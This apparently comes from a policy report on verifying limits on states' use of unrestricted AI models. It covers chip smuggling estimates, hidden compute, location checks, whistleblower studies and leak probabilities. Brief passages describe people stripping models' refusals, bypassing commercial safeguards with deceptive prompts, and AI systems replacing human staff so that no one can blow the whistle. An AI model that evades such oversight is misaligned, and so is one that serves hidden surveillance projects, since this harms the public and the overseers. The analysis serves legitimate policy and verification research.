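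Late discovery is less of a failure for mass use than for a single decisive use. Finding a project after the model has designed a weapon achieves little. But if a state plans to read everyone's messages for ten years, discovery after three could still prevent seven years of surveillance, provided someone can make the state stop.

### What outsiders could observe

Some uses reach outsiders directly. Baker and colleagues say that a monitor checking only public AI products would miss uses such as large disinformation operations and cyberattacks. The targets might notice these, though. A company whose network has been attacked can study the intruder's methods, and a social media platform can look for thousands of accounts that post similar text. An enemy might also capture a drone with a model inside and examine it.

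Such evidence rarely identifies the model or shows what its owner did to it. A skilled attacker may have used human programmers, an ordinary commercial model whose safeguards they bypassed with deceptive prompts, or an unrestricted model. Victims might be able to establish that a state attacked them, but not whether it broke a rule about AI. Baker and colleagues raise a similar problem for monitors who can test a model directly. If the model helps with something harmful, the monitors may not know whether someone removed its safeguards or they were already poor.

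Domestic surveillance is harder to detect from abroad. People may learn that the police have arrested a neighbour, but not that a model picked him out from his messages. A sudden rise in well-targeted arrests would be a clue, and lawyers or exiles might collect the cases. But informers and conventional software could produce the same pattern.

Other uses may never be visible to outsiders. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that some of the most consequential uses of AI happen behind closed doors, such as analyzing sensitive data and profiling users. War planning and advising a leader on how to get around a court could be hidden in the same way. A foreign government would see only the resulting decisions, which would look much the same if clever human advisers had suggested them.

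Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate how much computing five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Such estimates are useful for studying companies, which have investors and publish announcements, but they are much harder to make for a ministry that doesn't rent computing or sell services and keeps its electricity bills classified.

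### A trace that shrinks

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. Suppose the requirement falls to a third each year. A model that takes 3,000 chips and 90 days today would then take about 110 of the same chips, over the same 90 days, three years from now. Newer chips would reduce the number further. Baker and colleagues avoid defining large-scale computing in terms of today's chips, since what only industry can afford now may later be ordinary consumer equipment.

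The largest lawful projects are also growing, so a monitor would have many more large projects to check while the forbidden ones became smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch's records appeared in February 2025, and Epoch projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

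This makes it hard to set any threshold. A fixed threshold will cover more and more ordinary businesses, and the inspectors may not be able to keep up. If governments raise it along with the largest projects, as Baker and colleagues in effect propose, they can keep watching the most advanced models, but each year a state could train a more capable model below the threshold. A rising threshold may be acceptable if governments mainly fear the newest models, but it won't help people whose government can already do what it wants with an older one.

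Baker and colleagues mention a costly way to gain time by slowing the growth itself, with rules on making and acquiring chips and perhaps on expensive experiments with algorithms. Such rules could keep new training projects visible for longer, but they would not affect the models that governments have already downloaded, which nobody can take back.

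## How many chips a state can keep out of sight

Training or running a large model requires chips. A monitor who knew where every advanced chip was could at least ask what each one was doing, but many are already missing from the records. The best evidence of how many comes from prosecutors and journalists investigating smuggling into China, where the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips since October 2022.

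Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of the country's AI computing and 3% of the world's, or about as much as xAI had at the time. Epoch is 90% confident that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the top of that range, China would have smuggled in more AI computing than it bought legally and made itself combined.

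### The known cases

Epoch estimates the total number of smuggled chips in two ways, from evidence of diversion and from evidence of resale. Diversion is when chips leave the legal supply chain, and the evidence for it comes mostly from indictments and press investigations. Resale happens inside China, where reporters have interviewed dealers, seen contracts and photographed the chips. Nearly every smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

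The twelve diversion cases that Epoch collected from 2024 and 2025 involve about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two of the cases account for nearly nine-tenths of this computing power, and many of the allegations have yet to be proven in court.

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers. US prosecutors accuse several employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China through a front company. The indictment traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, but it claims the front company couldn't have stored or used most of what it ordered.

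The second case is a gap in the records of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia. According to the press reports that Epoch relies on, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips after its founding in 2023. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 chips, more than a third of the imports, are unaccounted for. They may not have gone to China, so Epoch's model allows for anywhere from none to all of them being there.

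Treaty monitors would likewise compare the chips a country acquired with the chips at its declared sites. The Megaspeed case shows that this comparison can reveal a large gap, at least when the supplier can see inside the data centres. The comparison can't show where the missing chips went or what they are being used for.

A visit from the supplier doesn't rule out smuggling either. One $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those that smugglers allegedly diverted.

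The other ten cases total only about 28,000 H100e, and the smallest involved a college student with six chips. Investigators have therefore mostly documented very large operations. But there is also plenty of evidence of smaller-scale trade. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors, many selling dozens of chips a month, and a dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Four or five orders of that size would supply the 1,000-chip fine-tuning job described earlier.

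### How Epoch gets from the cases to a total

To estimate total diversion, Epoch first discounts the known cases, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light:

total smuggled = known chips that reached China / share detected

Epoch's median estimate is that 25% of chip smuggling is detected, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%). This is a judgement, because undetected smuggling can't be counted. Epoch bases it partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments.

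The estimate of total diversion depends largely on the share of smuggling assumed to be detected. Epoch's median estimate is about 530,000 H100e, which at 25% detection implies roughly 130,000 H100e of known smuggling after the discounts. The table keeps the known amount fixed and changes only the share detected.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
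| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 165,000 |

Epoch's 90% range for this part of the study is 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the share detected could by itself account for most of that spread, and Epoch says it does not have the evidence to choose confidently between the extremes.

The resale estimate avoids this assumption. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. A typical case would be about 75 dealers selling 1,565 chips each, or 118,000 chips a year. Epoch then adds the chips that users import without a dealer, which it estimates at about 18% of the total. For both years together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an even wider range, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

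Epoch gets its headline figure by averaging random draws from the two estimates, with more weight on diversion. Averaging narrows the range, which is reasonable if the two estimates are wrong for different reasons. But both rely on investigative journalism, and some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. If reporters have missed a whole branch of the trade, both estimates will be too low and the published range will be too narrow.

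ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published a similar estimate of 452,000 H100e, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be, because ChinaTalk started from an estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch's resale model also draws on that estimate.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives other reasons to expect large-scale smuggling. It says that China has a long history of smuggling restricted American technology, which rarely led to penalties, and that American AI chips perform better and have more mature software than the chips available legally in China.

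### Smugglers and states

The smugglers got past export controls, which are much weaker than a treaty with inspections. The United States could question exporters and punish its own citizens, but it had no right to count chips in Chinese data centres. Selling the chips inside China isn't illegal there. Under a treaty, China would have to declare its chips, and a data hall full of undeclared chips would be a violation wherever they came from.

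Exporters must already trace buyers down the supply chain, but enforcement is incomplete, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. C4ADS recommends stricter checks on intermediaries and wants chip producers to verify that their products reach only authorised buyers. Its examples include a contract award for a facial recognition server at Minzu University of China, a university for ethnic minorities. A single server is far too small to find by counting a country's chips, yet surveillance is one of the uses of an unrestricted model that people fear most.

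In other ways, a state would be harder to catch than the smugglers were. Reporters can find dealers because dealers have to make themselves known to customers. Epoch says journalists have a harder time learning about chips that a user imports through its own companies, which is presumably how an intelligence service would import them.

The Chinese military has been surprisingly open about buying restricted chips. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found a network of 374 companies. Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips kept appearing in the military's records years after the United States restricted them. Many notices named the Nvidia products and appeared on official military procurement channels. The controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the purchases.

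Outsiders could learn a lot from these records because the military was breaking American rules, not Chinese ones, and had little reason to hide its purchases. If China signed a treaty limiting its military AI, its procurement offices could stop publishing such notices, so monitors shouldn't expect this source to remain available under an agreement.

If investigators detect a quarter of smuggling, their chance of detecting a particular project can still differ from 25%. If a state buys from ten dealers and each has an independent 25% chance of exposure, the chance that investigators expose at least one is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. For a state that makes only one purchase, it is 25%. But exposing a dealer may not identify the customer, and Epoch's evidence on the resale market covers sellers, not the chips' end users.

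Epoch made its estimate in April 2026, after the chips had arrived. Officials may have known more, and known it earlier. The US Commerce Department stopped Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public. But a monitor cannot work out which building to inspect from an estimate of the total computing that entered a country.

### Plan A's hidden computing

In its supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project forecasts how much computing China could hide from the inspections in Plan A if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement. According to a passage that a reader quoted in an online discussion of the plan, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States clear proof of a violation. This is an 80% interval, so the forecasters see a one in five chance that the true figure falls outside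 it.

The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100e. One of the plan's authors replied that this figure does not yet account for the chance of detecting the project later. The scenario assumes the world will have about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, and the median is about 0.75% of the total.

Astral Codex Ten instead reports that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 3 million H100e in 2029, slightly above the top of the quoted interval, so the 98.5% figure looks like a cautious estimate that allows for cheating rather than a best guess.

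In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says that about 99% of the computing useful for AI progress would be in large data centres owned by big companies. He concludes that inspectors needn't track down laptops or a start-up's "little server". But a ministry may need no more than a start-up's servers to alter a model.

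All these figures are forecasts of how well the plan would work, and the quoted interval assumes the United States carries it out competently. The project's researchers had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and remain very uncertain. As Friedman points out, the scenario allows only about three years to get from early prototypes to an almost complete count of the world's chips.

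Another reason for caution is that, by Epoch's estimate, smugglers had already moved 3% of the world's AI computing into China by the end of 2025, twice the share that Plan A expects to lose. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of those chips may sit in ordinary company data centres that China would declare. The smuggled chips will also matter less as the world builds more, since their 660,000 H100e would be only 0.3% of the 200 million in the scenario.

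Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that even a covert project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A would also require AI companies to publish their research methods, which would help a covert project. The AI Futures Project accepts this because it expects a shortage of chips to hold the covert project back.

### How much the hidden chips could do

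The table compares these stocks with two jobs discussed earlier: repeating the training of Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tuning a model on 1,000 chips for a week. It assumes that each H100e runs at the same useful speed as before, 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and that all the chips can work together.

| Stock of chips | H100e | Time to repeat Grok 4's training | Share needed for the 1,000-chip job |
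|---|---|---|---|
| Known diversion cases, rounded up | 300,000 | 48 days | 0.33% |
| Covert project in the Plan A scenario | 500,000 | 29 days | 0.20% |
| Epoch's median for smuggling into China | 660,000 | 22 days | 0.15% |
| Plan A's median for hidden computing | 1.5 million | 10 days | 0.07% |

The smuggled chips are spread among separate owners, possibly hundreds of companies, and a government that wanted to use them together would have to seize or rent them and connect them. The times in the table are therefore best cases. Scattered ownership makes a covert training run on the scale of Grok 4 much harder, but it hardly affects the fine-tuning job. A ministry that controlled only 1% of the chips in Epoch's median estimate would still have 6,600.

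A large training run also needs electricity, which is harder to hide than chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 500,000 H100s would draw 700 megawatts, about three-quarters as much as Colossus 2. Newer chips would need less power for the same work. The AI Futures Project calculated the power supply for an imagined covert project underneath a Chinese hydroelectric power station.

A state training a leading model in secret can use fewer chips to draw less power, which makes the site harder to notice, but training then takes longer. With 50,000 H100s, it would draw 70 megawatts and need about 290 days to repeat Grok 4's training. With 10,000, it would draw only 14 megawatts but need four years, and the model would be long out of date by the time it was finished.

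### States that don't need smugglers

Most of the evidence on hidden chips comes from a country that cannot legally buy the best ones. A country that makes its own chips, or can import them freely, doesn't need smugglers, so it leaves none of the traces that exposed Supermicro's front company.

China makes some AI chips, though far fewer than it wants. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes this to American and allied export controls, which have left SMIC, the manufacturer of Huawei's chips, stuck with an older production process. It deliberately assumes very high output of 800,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027.

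Given these numbers, China probably could not secretly build a leading project from domestic chips alone, since its companies want far more than Huawei can supply. But 1% of the assumed output for 2025 would be 8,000 chips. Even if the real output was half as large and each chip much weaker than an H100, the army could probably get enough to fine-tune a model. No foreign company would have a record of the sale. Inspectors would need to start counting chips at the Chinese factories before the army took its share.

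China can also import some chips legally. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the American limits. Epoch estimates that China bought almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100e, before the United States restricted that chip too in April 2025. In December 2025, the Trump administration opened a way to license exports of the more powerful H200, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Legal sales leave better records than smuggling, but those records only identify the buyer. A company that buys chips to run a shopping app can later lend them to the security services.

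Chinese customers can also use chips abroad. American rules generally allow them to rent computing in other countries, with some restrictions on the customer and the use. Epoch left these chips out of its estimate, and a count of every chip in China would miss them too. However, a court or regulator may be able to demand the customer's records from the foreign company whose data centre holds the chips, so an army that wants secrecy would have reason to avoid renting.

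The United States is at the opposite extreme. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that an American national project could assemble about 27 million H100e by combining existing chips with about $230 billion of new hardware a year. Those chips could perform around 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days, 600 times as many as were used to train Grok 4. Nobody could hide a project of that size, and Epoch doesn't suggest that anyone would try to.

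But a thousand chips would be one in 27,000 of that total. An American intelligence agency could buy them lawfully from a domestic supplier under a classified budget. No customs officer would have seen them cross a border, and the supplier's staff might have security clearances that forbid them to discuss the order. Export controls, which produced most of the evidence about China, would not apply to the sale. Another country would have to rely on its spies to learn about these chips, unless a treaty gave it access to Nvidia's domestic sales records.

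Countries without a chip industry are somewhere in between. They depend on a few foreign suppliers, who know roughly how many chips they have sold there. But a government could order chips through a national telecoms company or a university, which the supplier would see as an ordinary customer.

### What satellites and public surveys miss

If the sales records fail, a monitor can search for the data centres. Scher and Thiergart expected such searches to help only with sites of more than 50,000 chips, if at all. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site of that size draws about 70 megawatts, so it may need a new substation and a lot of cooling equipment. All the smuggled computing in Epoch's median estimate would fit into 14 sites below that size, or into 660 computer halls with 1,000 H100s each.

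Splitting the chips up like this would make it much harder to train one large model, but it would not hinder fine-tuning or running a separate copy of a finished model at each site. Satellites are therefore most useful for detecting new, large training centres.

Public surveys show how much can escape notice even when nobody is hiding it. Epoch AI keeps a database of large clusters of AI chips, and estimates that as of early 2025 it covered 10–20% of the world's clusters by computing power. Coverage varied a great deal:

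| Type of chip or owner | Share in Epoch's survey |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100s | 12% |
| Google's own AI chips | Less than 4% |
| Nvidia chips designed for sale in China | About 2% |
| Meta | 43% |
| Microsoft | 20% |
| Amazon's cloud business | 10% |
| Apple | 0% |

Epoch found less than half of Meta's computing power, and Meta was the company it covered best. It covered individual Chinese companies particularly poorly. It did better on China as a whole, finding 10–20% of the country's computing power from 2020 to 2024, but that share is based on another firm's estimate of the total, which may be wrong.

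Intelligence agencies have better satellites than Epoch and can intercept messages and recruit informants, so the survey does not show what they would miss. But it does mean that nobody outside those agencies has a reliable list of lawful AI clusters to check against when looking for unlawful ones. An unfamiliar data hall in a satellite photo is most likely one that its owner never announced.

### Checking where a chip is

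Governments could check where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. A trusted computer sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, which puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres from the computer. If the computer were in Kuala Lumpur, such a reply would rule out Shanghai, some 3,700 kilometres away.

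If all 136,000 chips in the Megaspeed case had supported this check, Nvidia could have found out which ones were still in the region without visiting each site. The method reveals only a chip's general location, so owners have less reason to object to it than to an inspection. Its main weakness is that anyone who extracted the secret key could send valid replies from somewhere else.

American rules do not yet require location checks on exported advanced chips. The House Select Committee, a congressional committee on competition with China, has urged Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require them. Shortly before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing, the Emerging Technology Observatory counted dozens of related measures that this Congress had proposed but not passed. In May 2026, CNAS (2026) was still recommending location verification, partly because smuggling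 diverts chips when American companies can't get enough.

The bill would make large-scale smuggling harder if Congress passed it, as long as the rules covered resellers and someone followed up when chips stopped responding. It would do less about chips already in China, because they may lack the necessary software and their owners have no reason to install it, and it would do nothing about Huawei's chips.

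Location checks also don't show what a chip is used for, which a monitor of unrestricted models needs to know. An American chip in an American intelligence agency's data centre would pass, because it is where the sales records say it should be. A legally exported H200 in Shanghai would pass too, whether it was running shopping recommendations or analysing intercepted messages.

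## Whether insiders would speak

A power meter can show that a computer hall is busy, but an engineer who works there may know what the hall is for, who ordered the model and which refusals the team removed. In the earlier example of the army base, only someone inside could have contradicted the story about weather forecasts.

Supporters of detection argue that a state can hide a building or make its own chips, but can't do the work without people. But an insider is a much less dependable source than a meter. He has to know enough, want to tell someone, and reach a person who will believe him and can act. A state can interfere at each point by dividing the work so that the technicians who replace broken chips never learn what the model does, watching its staff, and punishing anyone who talks.

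### Thirty people who spoke

The best recent evidence on motives comes from Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026). (Baker also led the study that proposed six layers of verification.) They chose 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and press reports to work out why each person spoke and what obstacles they faced.

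| Factor | Cases in which it was clearly present, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| **Motives** | |
| Moral concern | 26 |
| A grudge | 10 |
| Money | 8 |
| Hope of protection or anonymity | 8 |
| **Deterrents** | |
| Social pressure | 14 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 |
| Fear of legal consequences | 5 |

The true numbers may be higher, because the sources were often inconclusive. Whistleblowers were right to fear retaliation, which followed in at least 17 cases. Four people received death threats.

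Some of this is encouraging for a monitor. Six of the cases came from intelligence work, so secrecy laws do not silence everyone. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. But that could still be too late if a ministry needs only four weeks to alter a model. Half of the whistleblowers reported first to someone inside their own organisation, which would warn the people running a covert project.

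All 30 people spoke up and were heard, so the sample can't show how often people in the same position stay silent. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who kept quiet, but found it too patchy to publish separately. They also warn that famous cases may not be typical. For example, only four of the 30 sought anonymity, probably because a named whistleblower makes a better news story. Most cases were American, and most involved organisations with more than 10,000 employees.

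Because moral concern was so common, it matters whether the staff of a covert project would think they were doing wrong. They may see nothing wrong with removing a model's refusals. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, reports in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that employees of AI companies already use "helpful-only" models with few guardrails. An engineer could see the job as routine, or as a patriotic duty if the model is for planning a war. An engineer who learns that the model is being used to identify dissidents has a stronger reason to speak, but might not find out until the arrests have begun.

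### A formula for leaks

The scientist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long a secret can last. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a hoax as large as a faked moon landing would have come out by now. Suppose that N people know a secret, and that each has the same small chance p of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. When pN is small, his formula for the chance of exposure within t years is close to

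P = 1 − exp(−pNt)

To estimate p, he took three exposed secrets and assumed that the chance of each being exposed had reached at least 50% by the time it came out.

| Secret | People | Years | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a US internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10^-6 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10^-6 |
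| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10^-4 |

If 500 people know about a covert project for ten years, the lowest p gives about a 2% chance of a leak. For the chance to reach 50%, p would have to be about 1.4 × 10^-4, some 34 times higher. The p from the FBI case is higher still and gives about a 70% chance. A government therefore can't tell from Grimes's three cases whether such a project would probably stay secret.

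Grimes deliberately used the lowest value to favor the supposed conspirators, and even then a hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA would have failed within four years. The same choice may understate a covert AI project's risk of exposure. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case, for instance, are the entire staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 knew, p would be a hundred times higher, and the 500-person project would have more than an 80% chance of exposure.

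A second bias works in the opposite direction. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so exposed cases may make leaks look more likely than they are. If 100 projects each involved 500 people for ten years, and ten of the projects leaked after an average of five years, the true p would be about 2 × 10^-5. Applying Grimes's method to a typical exposed project would give 2.8 × 10^-4, 13 times too high.

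Grimes accepted that this bias was possible but expected his high estimates of how many people were involved to outweigh it. No one can check whether they do without knowing how many secrets have never come out.

Hagen also doubts that the three cases belong together. Researchers published the Tuskegee results openly in medical journals, while Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed PRISM, had to plan carefully and take enormous personal risks. A reader posting on the journal's website as nmrqip (2016) found an error in the formula for groups that shrink over time, described in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes (2016) fixed it in *Correction*, and the version for a group of constant size is still valid. Another reader, Martin Robbins, complained that nobody could derive a general value from three cases when one was more than 50 times the others. The editor replied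 that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had used the lowest.

Even a good estimate of p would be an average over very different people. In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that the risk this year does not depend on what happened before. But the risk that someone leaks may change when they are passed over for promotion, retire, or discover that their work has a new purpose. One leak may also encourage another.

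In the model, any leak also ends the secret. Hagen points out that confessions and rumours often fail to convince anyone, and that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed. A state fine-tuning an AI model might need to keep the secret for just a month.

### What the law protects

A potential whistleblower will want to know whether the law protects him. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies then complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them were still legal.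 An unrestricted model is usually legal too, so those laws may not protect an insider who reports one.

California's SB 53 partly addresses this. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks at the largest AI developers, if they have good reason to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, and the biggest companies must offer an anonymous internal channel. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an engineer who reported that his company was supplying the Pentagon with an unrestricted model could easily be left unprotected. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, explains that people dismissed for raising concerns about AI may also be able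 to sue under general laws against retaliation in California and New York.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report violations of the AI Act. The Act exempts purely military and national security systems, so reporting one of these is generally not reporting a violation. The directive also leaves member states' rules on classified information in place.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report violations of federal law, a company's failure to deal with a specific danger, or security weaknesses that could let foreigners steal the technology. Reports of such weaknesses might help expose a state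 that steals a model's weights. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If the old Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new one meets in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

Beri and Baker also want to pay whistleblowers. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects from their tips. This could work well against a company that helps with a covert project. But a government won't fine its own secret ministry, so a treaty body or a foreign government would have to fund the reward itself.

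An oversight body would also need enough staff to read the tips it receives. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. Its whistleblower office has only 30 to 50 employees. Among that many tips, a report about a covert AI project could wait unread until the project was over, and a state could add to the number by sending false reports.

### Classified work and harsher states

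People with classified knowledge have fewer options. An employee of an American intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general and, through that office, to the intelligence committees in Congress. The law excludes disagreements about policy from this category. If the defence secretary has ordered models without usage restrictions, as Hegseth did, an analyst's objection that this is dangerous may count only as a disagreement about policy. Even a successful complaint may never reach the public or foreign governments.

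An employee who goes to a journalist instead risks prosecution. Of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner lost it. Both went to prison for leaking American government secrets.

The risks are far greater in some other states. Chinese law permits execution in the most serious cases of passing state secrets abroad. A UN commission of inquiry found in 2014 that North Korea had sent whole families to prison camps for one member's alleged political crime. An engineer willing to risk prison might still stay silent to protect his parents. Beri and Baker suggest witness protection and special American visas for foreign informants, but these help only those who can leave with their families.

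Grimes took all three of his cases from the United States, so his figures can't show how much less often people talk under such threats. The rate is surely lower but not zero, since defectors from very repressive states have revealed secret weapons work.

### How many people would know

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini. The developers listed between 85 and 712 of them per model as core contributors. Someone training a leading model in secret would therefore probably need hundreds of specialists, plus officials and technicians. Altering an existing model would take far fewer people. The table combines assumed staff numbers with the lowest and highest of Grimes's estimates for p.

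| Work | People who know the purpose | Time | Chance of a leak, lowest p | Chance of a leak, highest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | 1,000 | 3 years | 1% | About 50% |
| Altering a model the state holds | 20 | 4 weeks | Less than 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Getting a version from a developer | 100 | 1 year | 0.04% | 2% |
| Using a model for mass surveillance | 1,000 | 5 years | 2% | About 70% |

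The second row doesn't depend much on Grimes's estimates. Suppose each of the 20 people has a 1% chance of talking in any year, which is about 40 times his highest estimate. The chance that someone talks during the four weeks of work is still only 1.5%, but it rises to 63% if all 20 have to keep the secret for five years. Insiders are therefore much more likely to reveal that a state has been using an unrestricted model than to stop it from making one.

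A small team also discourages leaks. If a secret known to 20 people gets out, investigators have only 20 suspects, and everyone on the team knows this. The state can fill a small team with people it trusts, while a project with 1,000 staff has to take many it hardly knows.

Only some of the people who work on a project can expose its purpose. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and at least a third were executives. A construction worker who reports an unusual computer hall gives inspectors a place to look, but the inspectors would still need someone who knew what the model was for.

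If a state gets the model from a developer, the developer's managers and lawyers are insiders too. They may object as a company, as Anthropic did, and a company can afford to go to court. But a state that expects objections can choose a more willing developer.

### Replacing the people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in the Forethought report that AI could remove much of this risk for the state. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order or reveal it. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do the same work while obeying one leader. Davidson and his colleagues imagine such systems developing new weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow". Their argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts, which they considered plausible within five to ten years of April 2025.

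Even partial automation would help a state keep a secret. If AI let a state cut the staff who knew about a three-year training project from 1,000 to 100, the chance of a leak at Grimes's highest p would fall from about 50% to 7%. Automation would do even more to keep surveillance secret, since a model that reads everyone's messages replaces thousands of people who might have talked about what they read.

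Until the state has its first obedient model, it must rely on people, or on AI systems that may refuse to help. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. Someone would then have to remove this behaviour or leave it out of training, and that person could talk. The safeguard would not stop a state that already has an unrestricted model and uses it to build the next one.

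Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain in any case, such as leaders, builders and maintenance workers. The leaders are the most likely of these to know what the project is for, but they are probably also the least likely to reveal it.

### Interviews and lie detectors

If a treaty lets inspectors interview staff, they can compare answers and look for contradictions without waiting for a volunteer. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their employer's confidential declarations, so that a technician could notice if one left out a data hall. The two sides would agree in advance on a narrow list of questions to protect other secrets. Regular private interviews with all staff would also make it safer for someone to talk, because the state couldn't tell who had said what.

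However, a group can rehearse a false story, and the state may keep the people who know most off the interview list. Interviews are probably most useful at large declared sites, where inspectors can choose whom to question from hundreds of staff, but they won't help with a team whose existence the state denies.

A reliable lie detector would make interviews much more useful. The US National Research Council's 2003 review of the polygraph found that polygraph tests about specific incidents distinguished lies from truth better than chance, but that the polygraph was too inaccurate for screening employees. A newer AI system distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory by analysing their faces and eye movements. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, mentions this result but expects such systems to do worse in the field.

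Suppose inspectors interview 500 people, ten of whom are lying. A test that is 98% accurate for both groups would flag about ten liars and ten honest people. At 80% accuracy, it would flag eight liars and 98 honest people. Inspectors could use the results to choose whom to question again, but not to accuse a government. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because people could abuse them. For example, a state could test its engineers every month to find out which of them had spoken to a foreigner.

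### Human sources in an age of AI

Foreign intelligence services can recruit insiders without a treaty. Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA until 2014, argues in the agency's journal that such sources will become more important as AI makes satellite analysis and interception cheap. (The article does not represent the CIA's official position.) Every major power will then have those capabilities, he argues, so a well-placed source will give a government more of an advantage over its rivals. Such a source may also know what leaders intend, or what is stored on a computer with no outside connection.

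Mulligan also expects AI to fill electronic channels with false material. A state might generate ten fake phone calls for every real one, so foreign services could no longer trust the calls they intercepted. An insider could tell them which calls were real. If AI makes electronic messages unsafe, a source can still pass information by leaving a memory card in a discarded paper cup.

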